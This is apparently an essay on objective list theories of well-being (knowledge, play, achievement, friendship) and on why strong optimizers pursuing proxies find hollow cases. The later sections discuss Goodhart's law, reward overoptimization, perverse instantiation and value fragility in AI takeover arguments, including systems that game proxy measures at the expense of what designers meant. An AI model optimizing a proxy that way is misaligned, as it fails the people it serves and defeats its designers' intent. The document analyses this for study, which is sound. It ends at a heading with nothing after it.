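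Hurka also needs a way to count truths, since anyone who knows one truth seems to know endless trivial variations on it. He suggests dividing truths into a large but finite number of kinds. Each further truth of the same kind then adds no value, or an amount that shrinks rapidly towards zero, so the value of a person's knowledge depends mostly on its diversity. He also values explanations that cover diverse facts. Newton's account of both falling bodies and planets was more illuminating than another explanation of similar facts would have been.

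He grants that nature does not supply this division into kinds. We make it by evaluative judgement, guided by the thought that it is better to know a greater variety of truths. Hurka can accept this, because he is describing a value and is free to use evaluative judgements to do it. But the engineer wanted a measure that would let the system tell valuable knowledge from worthless facts, and now has to make the same sort of judgement to sort the facts into kinds.

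### Ten thousand facts about sand

Much depends on the sorting. Suppose the engineer gives a fundamental law of physics a score of 0.9 and a fact about two grains of sand a score of 0.001. The law then scores 900 times as high as the sand fact. But if the system simply adds up the scores, ten thousand sand facts total 10, more than eleven times the law's score, and a cubic foot of desert contains far more facts than that.

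The engineer therefore follows Hurka's suggestion and makes each further fact of a kind count half as much as the last. The sand facts now score 0.001, 0.0005, 0.00025 and so on, so their total never exceeds 0.002. But the system can bring the total back up to about 2, more than twice the score of the law, by dividing the same ten thousand facts into a thousand kinds of ten each. One kind might cover distances between pale grains, another distances between dark grains, and another distances measured on a Tuesday.

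| How the system adds up the facts | 10,000 sand facts | One law |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10 | 0.9 |
| All the sand facts in one kind, each worth half the last | about 0.002 | 0.9 |
| The sand facts in 1,000 kinds, each worth half the last of its kind | about 2 | 0.9 |

Nobody has learned anything more in the last row than in the row above. "Distances measured on a Tuesday" is not a real kind of knowledge, but nothing in the formula rules it out. The engineer could discount similar kinds as well as similar facts, but would then need to say how similar two kinds are, a question Treanor left open.

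Relative generality doesn't solve the problem either. The fact that some grains all lie within the same cubic foot of sand explains why any two of them are less than two feet apart. In the simple model, someone who uses this fact to explain ten thousand such facts has a truth worth 10,001 units. Hurka attaches no importance to his numbers and would give more credit for explaining varied truths than similar ones, but then the result again depends on how truths are divided into kinds.

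A minimum score of 0.01, below which facts count for nothing, would make sand worthless however the system sorts it. Hurka rejects such thresholds because a large number of facts just below the line would together be worth less than a single fact just above it. A million facts scoring 0.0099 each would be worth less than one scoring 0.0101, although the difference between any two of them is negligible. The system would also favor facts just above the threshold. A thousand facts at 0.011 each total 11, so the feed would move from sand to something very slightly better.

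### Curiosity and understanding

Alston's restriction to matters of interest or importance offers a different test. It explains why the distance between two grains of sand is worthless to nearly everyone but might matter to a geologist, and why news from an estranged father matters so much to his daughter. But if interest were enough, the Harvard mathematician who wants only to count blades of grass would gain worthwhile knowledge by counting them. An objective list theorist may not want to say that. Trivia can also easily be made to pass the test by changing people's interests. A feed that ends every item with a teasing question can make readers curious about the next piece of trivia and then satisfy that curiosity. "Importance to us" would rule this out if it meant more than interest, but then it would need its own explanation.

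Other philosophers think we value knowledge too highly and that understanding is what matters. In his 2003 book *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding*, Jonathan Kvanvig argues that understanding has a distinctive value that knowledge lacks. DePaul and Grimm (2007), in *Review Essay on Jonathan Kvanvig’s The Value of Knowledge*, call the book a pioneering work of "value-driven epistemology", on which an account of knowledge or understanding should fit, and ideally explain, the fact that people value it. Duncan Pritchard gives a reason for preferring understanding. Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, describe his view that understanding why something is so always involves a strong cognitive achievement, roughly a success that takes significant ability or overcomes a serious obstacle. Knowledge often requires neither. A reader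 of the feed can learn that ice floats because it is less dense than water, and repeat this correctly, without grasping what density has to do with floating.

Whiting, in *Epistemic value and achievement*, objects that appealing to achievement explains the value of coming to understand something, but not the value of understanding it afterwards. If the value lies in coming to understand, a system that gives people finished explanations may deprive them of much of it, whereas if it lies in the understanding they end up with, the easiest route may be the best.

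Hurka sees no need to choose between knowledge and understanding. He thinks understanding consists in seeing how truths are connected, and that it is best when the connected beliefs are knowledge. Some philosophers say people can understand something through a false explanation. Hurka thinks the relations between the beliefs in such an explanation can still have value, though less, and that whether to call the result understanding is only a question of words.

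Requiring understanding rules out facts from a telephone directory or a tape measure, since a list of numbers contains nothing to understand. But people can also understand trivial things. Someone could work out why one lawn has more blades of grass than the next, tracing the difference to shade and drainage. This understanding is surely better than a bare count, but how much better it makes a life still depends on its significance. A smooth explanation may also give readers only a counterfeit of understanding, where they feel that they understand but could not answer a single further question.

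### Proofs that nobody understands

Mathematicians argued publicly about these matters in 2026. On 11 September, Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, himself included (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). A week earlier, AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving them "is only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

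The proxy used to work because a person's solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss these ideas, simplify them and connect them with earlier work until, ideally, a student could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems to develop their skills, not just to get the answers. AI can supply an answer without any of this happening. The medallists fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements ever faster could destroy fertile ground for new ideas, although they also think that AI could enhance real mathematical study.

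Unlike the facts in the trivia feed, the theorems are important. Someone who learns from a computer-checked proof that a great theorem is true has "important knowledge" on any ordinary reading. In Hurka's terms, the theorem may have great intrinsic generality, but it has no relative generality for this person until they use it to explain something else. Restricting the good to important knowledge would therefore exclude trivial facts but still miss what the medallists want.

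Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding can't be separated from useful answers, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. If he is right, even someone who wanted only results from mathematicians, and not explanations, would have a reason to care about understanding.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, agrees that people learn a great deal from working on problems. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by writing out the cubes and taking the differences between them, then the differences between the differences. He never found a proof, but he later understood difference sequences much better than he would have from lessons alone. He disagrees about the goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems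 and value understanding as a means, while others mainly want to understand and value problems as a means. Gowers thinks there are mathematicians all along this spectrum and doesn't want to tell many of them, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. A list theorist could count part of what the problem-solvers value as achievement and count understanding as knowledge, so the declaration may be right about one good without covering everything that makes mathematics worth doing.

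Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a sharper reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding changes over time and that expertise has always been selective. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't digested. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an undigested proof is worthless, because a mathematician can use a theorem to explain other things without following its proof. But it doesn't show that nothing is lost if people stop digesting proofs altogether.

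In the same pair of responses, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, points out that universities and journals rewarded output long before AI could produce it. Departments count papers and citations, and postdocs' careers depend on their publication lists. He finds it strange to build such institutions and then blame machines for becoming so efficient at producing what the institutions reward.

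Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, asks which proxy should replace proofs and proposes giving academic credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations". Such explanations are closer than proofs to what the medallists value. A computer can check a proof line by line, but the best evidence that an explanation is compelling is that its readers come to understand something, and finding that out takes their time.

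## When is play empty?

Unlike Frankena, Hooker, Rice and Fletcher, the legal philosopher John Finnis included play on his list of basic goods, published in 1980. The other six are life, knowledge, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. His reason was that everyone can see the point of performances that "have no point beyond the performance itself" (quoted in Tollefsen, 2020, *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights*). These can be solitary or social, strenuous or relaxed, and may follow strict rules or hardly any.

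In 2011 Finnis proposed a different description of this good, "excellence-in-performance, for its own sake", which covers work as well as play. Tollefsen thinks it still fits children's play. A child serving tea to an imaginary friend follows simple, mostly unspoken rules and can do it well. But few parents would think the tea party's value to the child depends on how well it goes. If play is good because of what players accomplish, much of children's play is poor, but a difficult game may also be poor play if play is good for some other reason.

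Playing is also different from playing a game. Ridge (2021), in *Games and the Good Life*, points out that a child frolicking on a hill is playing but not playing a game. A jaded footballer who turns up only for the money is playing a game but is not playing in the child's sense. So even if the engineer's system has given everyone a game, they may not be playing in that sense either.

### Suits's definition of a game

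Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that games have no common essence, only overlapping resemblances. Bernard Suits disagreed, and in *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In *Games and the Good*, Hurka and Tasioulas give rival accounts of why games are valuable, and Hurka's account builds on Suits's definition.

Hurka's main example is golf. Golfers try to get a ball into a hole in the ground, a goal that anyone could understand without having heard of golf. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of doing this, such as carrying the ball down the fairway and dropping it in. Golfers accept these rules willingly, because without them there would be no golf. This last condition excludes a farmer who harvests his field by hand because he can't afford a machine. He also uses inefficient means, but he would switch to the machine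 if he could.

Now suppose the engineer's game consists of a button and a counter. Each click adds one to the counter, and the goal is to reach a million, which takes more than 55 hours at five clicks a second. A player could get there sooner by editing the saved file or running a script that clicks, but the rules forbid both. If the player accepts these rules because there would be no game without them, the clicking meets all of Suits's conditions.

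This would not trouble Hurka. He grants that rock, paper, scissors is a game, since its rules forbid the easy method of waiting to see the opponent's throw, but he thinks playing it has little value, and he defends only good games. Tasioulas thinks the definition is also too broad because it counts lawful war as a game, since an army pursues a goal under rules that bar some efficient means. Ridge (2019), in *Play and games*, replies that this hardly matters to Hurka's account of value, which would work just as well with a narrower definition.

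### Difficulty

Hurka thinks the clicking game lacks difficulty. He argues that difficult activities are good in themselves, partly because difficulty seems to make something an achievement. Tying a shoelace is not an achievement for most people, and building up a successful business is a greater one than making a single sale. He also draws on Nozick's experience machine, which he thinks deprives its users of both knowledge and achievement. Knowledge is a match between mind and world in which the mind fits the world, while achievement is a match in which someone has changed the world to fit their mind.

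Hurka therefore measures achievements with the same simple model as knowledge, except that a goal gains extra units from the other goals that served as means to it. If each click counts as a goal, reaching a million clicks is worth 1,000,001 units. Hurka answers that we may deny significant value to achievements whose smaller goals are all of "the same repetitive type". Golf is better because it requires long drives, accurate approach shots, putting, escapes from bunkers and strategic decisions. But a designer could add a red button that requires quick clicks and a blue one that requires slow clicks. Someone then has to judge whether these are different types of task, just as someone had to judge whether distances measured on a Tuesday were a separate kind of knowledge.

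People who play a good game for its own sake love its difficulty, and Hurka thinks that loving something good for what makes it good is a further good. But he concludes that playing games would not appear on a list of basic goods, because its value comes from the difficulty and the love of it. Fletcher allows defenders of a shorter list to give this kind of reply.

Gwen Bradford, a former student of Hurka's, measures difficulty by effort, not complexity. Gingerich (2018) explains in *Freedom and the Value of Games* that Bradford considers how much intense effort an activity takes and how long the effort lasts. She thinks achievements are valuable because they exercise two distinctively human capacities, reason and the will, in a single course of action. A click takes no intense effort, but forcing oneself to keep clicking for 55 hours might.

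Tasioulas tests the appeal to difficulty with a version of Rawls's grass-counter. Joe counts the blades of grass on as many lawns as he can in a year and remembers every total. His rules require him to count by hand for twelve hours a day and to fast every other day. He finds this fulfilling but gets little pleasure from it, and he is ten times as good at it as an amateur would be. The counting is certainly hard, but Tasioulas sees almost no value in it. He then changes the example so that Joe enjoys counting, doesn't take it seriously and does it for no more than seven days a year, alongside other competitors who hold an annual festival. Joe's skill now seems worth something. This is good evidence against Hurka and Bradford, because the changes make the counting easier, if anything.

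Tasioulas concludes that overcoming difficulty is valuable only when the activity is worthwhile in some other way, and that in games this other value is typically play. Ridge agrees that difficulty needs support from another value but thinks many values can provide it. A chess combination can be beautiful or even funny, and games also keep people fit and bring friends together. Bradford can reply that a pointless achievement still has some value, though less than one with a worthwhile aim. Ridge doubts she can say that a pointless achievement like Joe's year has very little value, because on her view greater difficulty adds value and his year is extremely difficult.

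People's intuitions differ about when play is empty. *Guinness World Records* recognised a man whose fingernails had grown to more than nine metres in total. He could no longer open his left hand, and felt pain in it with every heartbeat. Those who admire him may be responding to his perseverance. Ridge accepts that perseverance is a virtue, but points out that people can waste a virtue on a worthless project.

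### A game the player always narrowly wins

Hurka says that a good game must be neither too easy nor too hard. A designer could take this further and build a game that adjusts to its players so that they always win, but only just. The game might set chess problems that the player can barely solve and make them harder as the player improves. Or it might supply a chess opponent that is programmed to blunder whenever the player is about to lose. The player may feel equally triumphant in both cases.

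The winner of the rigged chess games is more like a lottery winner than like the solver of the chess problems, who has really solved them. According to *The intrinsic value of achievements* (2017), a blog post on Bradford's theory, she would deny that winning a lottery is an achievement, however unlikely the win, because the winner did not bring it about through skill, or in her terms by "competent causation". The player in the rigged games may find some clever moves, and those are real accomplishments, but the victory is a counterfeit achievement because it would have come anyway.

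The games may still have been real play. Parents often play games with their children without trying to win, and Ridge argues that they are still playing. A child who wins at draughts because her father let her has not achieved much, but it would be odd to call their game empty. Ridge also separates achievement from the value of an engaging challenge. Chess players rarely say that they play to achieve something. They are more likely to mention the challenge, which the loser of a close game enjoys too. The rigged opponent provides a challenge until it starts to blunder, but the player is wrong about what is at stake.

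### Fun, struggle and compulsion

Ridge defines playing as engaging in an unscripted activity for the fun of it. Riding a roller coaster is fun but too passive to be play. Work on an assembly line is active but scripted, because fixed rules settle what the worker does next. Chess isn't scripted in this way, because its rules leave players many choices and the players can agree to drop the rules on a whim. Ridge suggests that drudgery, rather than work, is the opposite of play, and describes it as highly scripted and miserably repetitive. The clicking game fits that description well. Someone might still play with it for a few minutes by clicking along to a song, but the rest of the 55 hours would be drudgery, even though all of them would count as playing a game on Suits's definition.

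In *Fun and (striving) games* (Ridge, 2021), the difference lies partly in whether the player takes an attitude Ridge calls the playful stance. Players with this attitude feel safe and free of anxiety, notice odd or unexpected features of their situation, and are ready to experiment. A playful chess player who could win with routine moves will look for a more surprising way to win.

He proposes the playful stance as an addition to the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's theory of striving play. In striving play, people adopt the goal of winning because they want the struggle, whereas people usually struggle because they want the result. Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* retells a story of Nguyen's about rock climbing. He badly wanted to finish a climb one grade harder than any he had done, and the more he wanted it, the worse he climbed. After another climber told him to savour the moment, he began to enjoy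 the small adjustments and the twists of his hips, and even dreamed about them. He still aimed for the top, but reaching it was no longer why he climbed.

The idea of striving play explains how a worthless goal can shape a worthwhile activity. But Ridge argues that striving play can also become obsessive. His example is David Sudnow's experience with the Atari game *Breakout*. Sudnow practised its sequences in his head while walking down the street or twirling a salt shaker in a café, and in a Japanese restaurant the rectangles of a paper trellis reminded him of the game. He wrote that "the prize seemed to be just holding on". *Breakout* takes skill, and Sudnow seems to have wanted the struggle for its own sake, so neither the demand for difficulty nor the idea of striving play explains what was wrong. Ridge thinks the game had impoverished Sudnow's autonomy and that a more playful attitude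 would have helped.

The anecdote is not conclusive. A chess master may also rehearse moves over dinner, and Johan Huizinga, the historian whose book on play influenced Finnis, described play as absorbing the player "intensely and utterly". It would be more useful to know whether Sudnow would have stopped if he had had a good reason to. His description doesn't settle this, although "just waiting to get back to the game" suggests he might not have.

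People can also be playful while caring about winning. Ridge (2021), in *Illusory attitudes and the playful stoic*, finds a psychological tension between earnest competition and playing in the child's sense, but no contradiction. Hurka's example of the baseball player Pete Rose suggests that some people manage both. Rose was notorious for how much he would do to win, but late in a World Series game he told the other team's coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. His team lost, and afterwards he said much the same to his manager.

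### Does play need to be worth anything?

These tests may seem misguided. Play is supposed to be free of purpose, so anyone who complains that a game is pointless has apparently misunderstood play. Tasioulas has some sympathy with this objection and criticises "the invasion of play by the rhetoric of achievement". A pensioner's weekly bingo, a game of blind man's buff and a football match in a factory's lunch break are all good without being accomplishments.

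But something can lack a further purpose and still go badly. Klein, writing on the philosophy of sport, compares play with friendship, which people choose both for its own sake and as part of a good life. Natasha's friendship with Ivor was a failure even though friendship needs no purpose beyond itself. As Ridge points out, people can do banal or evil things for their own sake, so this motive does not make an activity good.

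The objection is still right about importance. Knowledge of a trivial fact is poor knowledge, but bingo can be perfectly good play even though nothing important depends on it. Joe's grass-counting is not a counterexample, because he follows a punishing routine with little pleasure and so is not playing on Ridge's definition. His grass-counting is instead a hollow achievement.

Play may instead become hollow when players lose their freedom. Gingerich argues that games are valuable partly because they let players experience freedom. Nobody has to play, and many games leave players free to choose among strategies, stories or even goals. In *The Quiet Year*, players draw a map of a community after an apocalypse and make up its history together. This is probably easier than chess, but it gives them more freedom and is to that extent better. By contrast, Gingerich says that "grinding" in computer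 games, where players keep repeating a task to advance a character, does not in itself give them the experience of freedom.

This explains most of the hollow cases. Players of the clicking game decide only whether to continue, and compulsive players can't freely decide even that. The rigged chess game is less obvious because its players make choices. But Gingerich is interested only in accurate experiences of freedom, and these players wrongly believe that their choices determine who wins. A child whose father lets her win has the same false belief, so the deception may remove one of the goods of a game without making the play worthless.

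Freedom can't be the only thing that makes games good, since an expert who sees the one best move at every turn has little freedom and may be playing superbly. Freedom also doesn't determine how much of a life to spend on play. Someone could freely play bingo every day for fifty years and miss out on a lot of friendship, knowledge or achievement, but more important games wouldn't make up for that loss. An engineer can't tell whether play is empty by inspecting the game alone, because the same puzzle can be play for one person and a compulsion for another, and a record of minutes played doesn't distinguish them. The difference matters for gambling machines and for apps whose points gradually replace users' original values.

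### Suits's utopia

Suits believed that playing games was the greatest good. At the end of *The Grasshopper* he imagines a utopia where machines meet every material need and computers hold all knowledge, so neither work nor science has any point. He argues that love, friendship and art could not replace them, and that people could only take on unnecessary obstacles. One inhabitant could order a house by telepathy, but builds it by carpentry because that requires more skill.

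Even if Suits is right about what would remain, the last activity left is not necessarily the best. Ridge takes the thought experiment to show only that games are an unusually resilient source of value. He finds this hopeful. Some theologians have argued that life without adversity would be boring or pointless, but if people can invent their own obstacles, they don't need disease and disaster to make their lives worthwhile.

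Hurka thinks the utopia would lack an important good, which is producing other goods that would not otherwise exist. Its inhabitants could go through the complicated procedures of farming or medicine, but nobody would eat or recover because of them. For the same reason, he admires Nelson Mandela more than Garry Kasparov. He adds that such a world might still be better on balance than any in which people's work is needed, just as a world without suffering might be best even though it has no room for compassion towards real pain.

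Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, argues that Suits' case for his utopia fails on its own grounds. The utopia depends on a culture in which nobody needs to do anything as a means to something else. Yorke thinks people today can't imagine such a culture or the games its members would play, so they have no good reason to accept that playing those games would be the ideal life.

Another difficulty is whether the inhabitants play freely. Yorke notes that, for Suits, a game that someone has to play for any reason does not count as gameplay, and describes the inhabitants as facing a dilemma between games and suicide. If they play because the only alternative is unbearable boredom, it is doubtful that their play is voluntary. A defender of Suits could answer that having only one kind of worthwhile activity is not the same as being forced into it, especially when that kind includes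 carpentry, farming and chess. This seems right for an inhabitant who could stop building a house for a month and be content, but it is less convincing for one who dreads finishing the house.

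## Why would a powerful optimizer find the hollow cases?

The engineer's descriptions of friendship, knowledge and play would do little harm in ordinary life. Someone who seeks a friend by looking for a person who listens, remembers birthdays and answers messages will usually find a person who cares, because most people do these things out of care. But the description covers only the behavior, so a system that searches for whatever produces the most of it will also find ways to produce it without any care.

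A powerful optimizer is more likely than a person to find hollow cases partly because it examines more candidates. Suppose that one in a million things that fit the description is hollow, and that the hollow ones score highest. A person who meets ten candidates has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting a hollow one, so the description is reliable enough for them. A system that examines ten million will find about ten hollow ones, and because it picks the top scorer, it will almost always pick one of them.

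Hollow cases also tend to score highest because they take fewer resources to produce. A system can use the resources it saves on features the description leaves out to improve the features the description mentions. For example, a chatbot can answer messages at four every morning, which a friend with a job and a family can't do.

The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses several ways this happens. In the mildest, the measure is true worth plus random error, so the top scorer owes part of its score to luck and tends to be worth less than the score suggests. But if worth and error both follow a bell curve, a higher score still means more worth on average. If the two vary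 equally, each extra point of score brings an average of half a point of worth. With this kind of error, the engineer would get friends who are overrated but not hollow.

Two other kinds of failure are more serious. Sometimes a sign and the thing it indicates go together only because one causes the other, or because both have the same cause. Caring about people leads to remembering their birthdays, but sending birthday messages doesn't lead to caring, so a system that maximizes the messages produces a counterfeit. In other cases the correlation holds only within a familiar range. People who know more facts usually understand more of the world, but this isn't true of someone like Treanor's Jones with his tape measure.

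### Perverse instantiation and the fragility of value

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a system meets the stated criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. A system with the goal of making people smile could paralyse their facial muscles into permanent smiles. If the programmers change the goal to making people happy, it could implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom allows that the system may know that nobody meant this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

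Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that a goal can fail this badly even if it leaves out only one thing. He imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It would spend the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience". Another mind has a nearly complete account of which feelings people enjoy but lacks the idea that these feelings should be about something real, so it becomes its own experience machine. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys the discoveries. Yudkowsky is not sure such a mind is possible.

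Each mind lacks a condition that people rarely state. Hurka suggests that further facts of the same kind add little or no value, which limits the value of repetition in knowledge as boredom does in experience. Yudkowsky claims that more than one such omission would be this serious, not that every one would be. His examples also depend on hedonism being false, since a hedonist may see nothing wrong with repeating the best possible experience for ever.

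### Ten units to spend on a companion

A calculation shows how a reasonable measure can work well at first and then fail completely. Suppose the engineer's system has ten units of design effort to divide between a companion's attentiveness, *a*, and its independence, *d*, meaning that it has its own interests and is willing to disagree. The companion's true worth is the square root of the product of *a* and *d*, so a companion that lacks either quality is worth nothing. The engineer can easily measure attentiveness but not independence, so the proxy counts only *a*.

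| Attentiveness (*a*), which is also the proxy score | Independence (*d*) | True worth, √(*a* × *d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the first version of the companion is rather inattentive, with a split of 2 and 8, raising the proxy score improves it until the split is even and its worth peaks at 5. Moderate optimization pressure pushes the split past that point to 7 and 3, but the worth is still 4.6, and users might not notice the loss. Under full pressure the split reaches 10 and 0, and the worth falls to zero. The fall is steepest at the end. Worth drops by 2 points as attentiveness rises from 5 to 9 units, and by another 3 with the tenth unit. An engineer who tested the proxy with a weak optimizer would therefore have good evidence that it worked.

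The result depends on the formula for true worth. If worth were the average of *a* and *d*, every split would be worth 5 and the incomplete proxy would do no harm. Multiplying makes sense only when each quality is necessary. That seems right for some conditions of friendship, because constant attention from something that doesn't care about you isn't even partial friendship.

### Goals that leave attributes out

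Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result. They describe the state of the world by *L* attributes that a person cares about, each with a lowest possible level. The person's utility is continuous and increases with every attribute. So does the cost, which must stay within a fixed limit because resources are limited. A robot receives a proxy that increases with some of the attributes but leaves out at least one, and it keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

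Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final. The companion's independence falls to zero for the same reason.

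This may not matter much if the lowest level is harmless. The second theorem covers cases where it is not. For any level of utility *u*, however low, fully optimizing the proxy will eventually bring utility down to *u* or below if a missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every *u* and every such proxy if and only if, for each *u*, the possible states with utility of at least *u* form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Raising one attribute indefinitely then means lowering another indefinitely, and eventually the loss outweighs the gain.

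Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. In this example, utility eventually drops below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers include in the proxy.

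The theorem assumes that the robot can lower one attribute and keep the others, so it doesn't prove that care and attentiveness can be separated. Among human beings they often can't be, or only with the effort that Natasha put into deceiving Ivor, but a chatbot makes the separation easy. The theorem's most alarming conclusion, that utility falls without limit, also applies less to hollow goods, because it requires that a missing attribute can become bad without limit. A hollow friendship leaves a person without a friend, which is a limited loss.

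Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. If the robot keeps the attributes missing from the proxy at their current levels, every gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. With independence fixed at 3, for example, the system could raise attentiveness to 7 but no further. But they acknowledge that it is hard to tell a robot to leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can keep updating the proxy so that it counts whatever matters most at the time. In their model this works if the robot wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond.

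### When an inexact goal is harmless

A goal doesn't have to be perfect to be safe. Suppose that, for every possible outcome, the proxy score *P* is within some small amount ε of the true value *V*. Let *x* be the outcome that is really best and *y* the outcome with the highest proxy score, which the optimizer therefore chooses. The true value of *y* is at least its proxy score minus ε. That score is at least as high as the score of *x*, which in turn is at least the true value of *x* minus ε. So

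*V*(*y*) ≥ *P*(*y*) − ε ≥ *P*(*x*) − ε ≥ *V*(*x*) − 2ε.

If the proxy is never wrong by more than ε, the optimizer loses at most 2ε, however powerful it is. For example, if the proxy were never wrong by more than 0.1 on the companion's five-point scale, the user could lose at most 0.2 points.

The proxy in the example is much less accurate than this, but the engineer might not discover that from ordinary companions. If they all have between 4 and 6 units of attentiveness, the proxy is never wrong by more than about 1.1. A system that could build only companions like these would choose 6 and 4, and lose just 0.1. At 10 and 0, however, the proxy is wrong by 10. The danger comes from a proxy that generalizes badly, one accurate enough in familiar cases but wildly wrong in others. Measuring familiar companions more precisely would not remove this danger.

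When errors have no upper limit, the effect of optimizing a proxy depends heavily on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing a measure too far is merely useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that where the large errors fall also matters, and describes a mathematical case in which they coincide with low true value, so that maximizing the proxy minimizes the goal. In the ten-unit companion example, too, the proxy is furthest from the truth exactly where the companion is worthless.

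Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider how much designers would have to tell a very capable system about what they want. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold that even a policy chosen in complete ignorance could meet on average. Under their conditions, a system that fully optimizes a fixed goal avoids catastrophe only if the goal contains an impractically large amount of information. Designers can usually patch a failure once they identify it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

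Their main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one tells you nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation, though they argue that generalizing among similar outcomes would probably not solve the problem. People certainly do generalize about friendship, since anyone who sees why Natasha was not Ivor's friend can also see what is wrong with a con artist. The theorem is therefore better evidence about goals that consist of separate verdicts than about goals that capture the reason behind them. Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which says that, under a mild condition, even a little information about what people want is enough for some proxy to do good if the system optimizes it only moderately. The companion that stops at 7 and 3 is an example.

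### Is value really fragile?

In *On the fragility of values*, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that values are fragile in one sense and robust in another. He imagines a hundred valuable components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and a system whose goal is to maximize whichever is lowest, so that none gets lost. If the programmers forget autonomy, the system has no reason to raise it above zero. The resulting world then scores zero by the original standard, however well it does on the other ninety-nine components.

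Armstrong points out that the two goals assign very different values to that world, even though they look almost identical when written down. Now suppose the programmers include all hundred components and add an irrelevant term that is always between 0 and 1. The system will never lose more than one unit of real value, because the irrelevant term can't make up for a larger loss. Armstrong concludes that values are fragile while people are defining them, but reasonably robust once the definition is complete. The same conclusion follows from the 2ε bound, but it is of little help to an engineer who is still writing the definition.

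One commenter objected that a system can produce plenty of something without aiming at it, as the modern world does with carbon dioxide. Autonomy may therefore survive even if the programmers forget it, if it helps people get other things they value. Armstrong replied that such by-products are unusual, since the world mass-produces only a few of the possible molecules. Another commenter complained that Armstrong's system would reject a change that made almost every component a thousand times better if it made the lowest one very slightly worse.

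That complaint has some force against applying the model to a whole life. A life without play can still be good, and few list theorists would give it a score of zero. The model works better for the conditions within a single good, because a relationship without mutual care is not a friendship, whatever else it contains.

*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. In another essay, *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith gives the closest thing to a formal argument for it that he has seen. Two goals may agree well over the outcomes that people normally consider, but extreme optimization searches a much larger space, where the goals may no longer be correlated. If they are not, a top score on one goal gives no information about the score on the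 other, and the best guess is that the outcome is only as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is not good at all.

Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, because its defenders need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. He also mentions Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples involve quite specific small differences. A goal without boredom may end in disaster, but it doesn't follow that most small errors would. The argument also seems to apply to people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repeated bliss or life in an experience machine. If any difference in values were fatal, almost everyone would have to regard a future shaped by anyone else's values as worthless. Carlsmith thinks many people's values would produce a far better future than that.

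Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, grants that value is fragile when a system has goals for the long-term future and optimizes extremely hard for them. But he points out that a concept can also be used without optimizing for it. Sorting pictures of cats from other pictures probably takes a less exact concept of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible. Similarly, an honest person usually rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action available.

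The engineer could likewise use a definition of friendship to reject companions that are not friends, instead of looking for the one with the highest score. This would help, but perhaps not for long if the system also had to keep costs down. It would then search for the cheapest companion that passed the test, which is likely to be one that passes only by mistake. Carlsmith acknowledges a related worry, that a system with long-term goals may find the nearest strategy that its other rules fail to block.

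Yudkowsky now puts less weight on the old thesis, though not because he has become more hopeful. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current technology is too crude to produce an AI that shares all human values except one or two. He expects AI systems to have goals that look roughly right in training but are maximized by outcomes very different from what people hoped for. He and his critics agree that the main issue is how goals generalize.

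### Experiments with learned reward models

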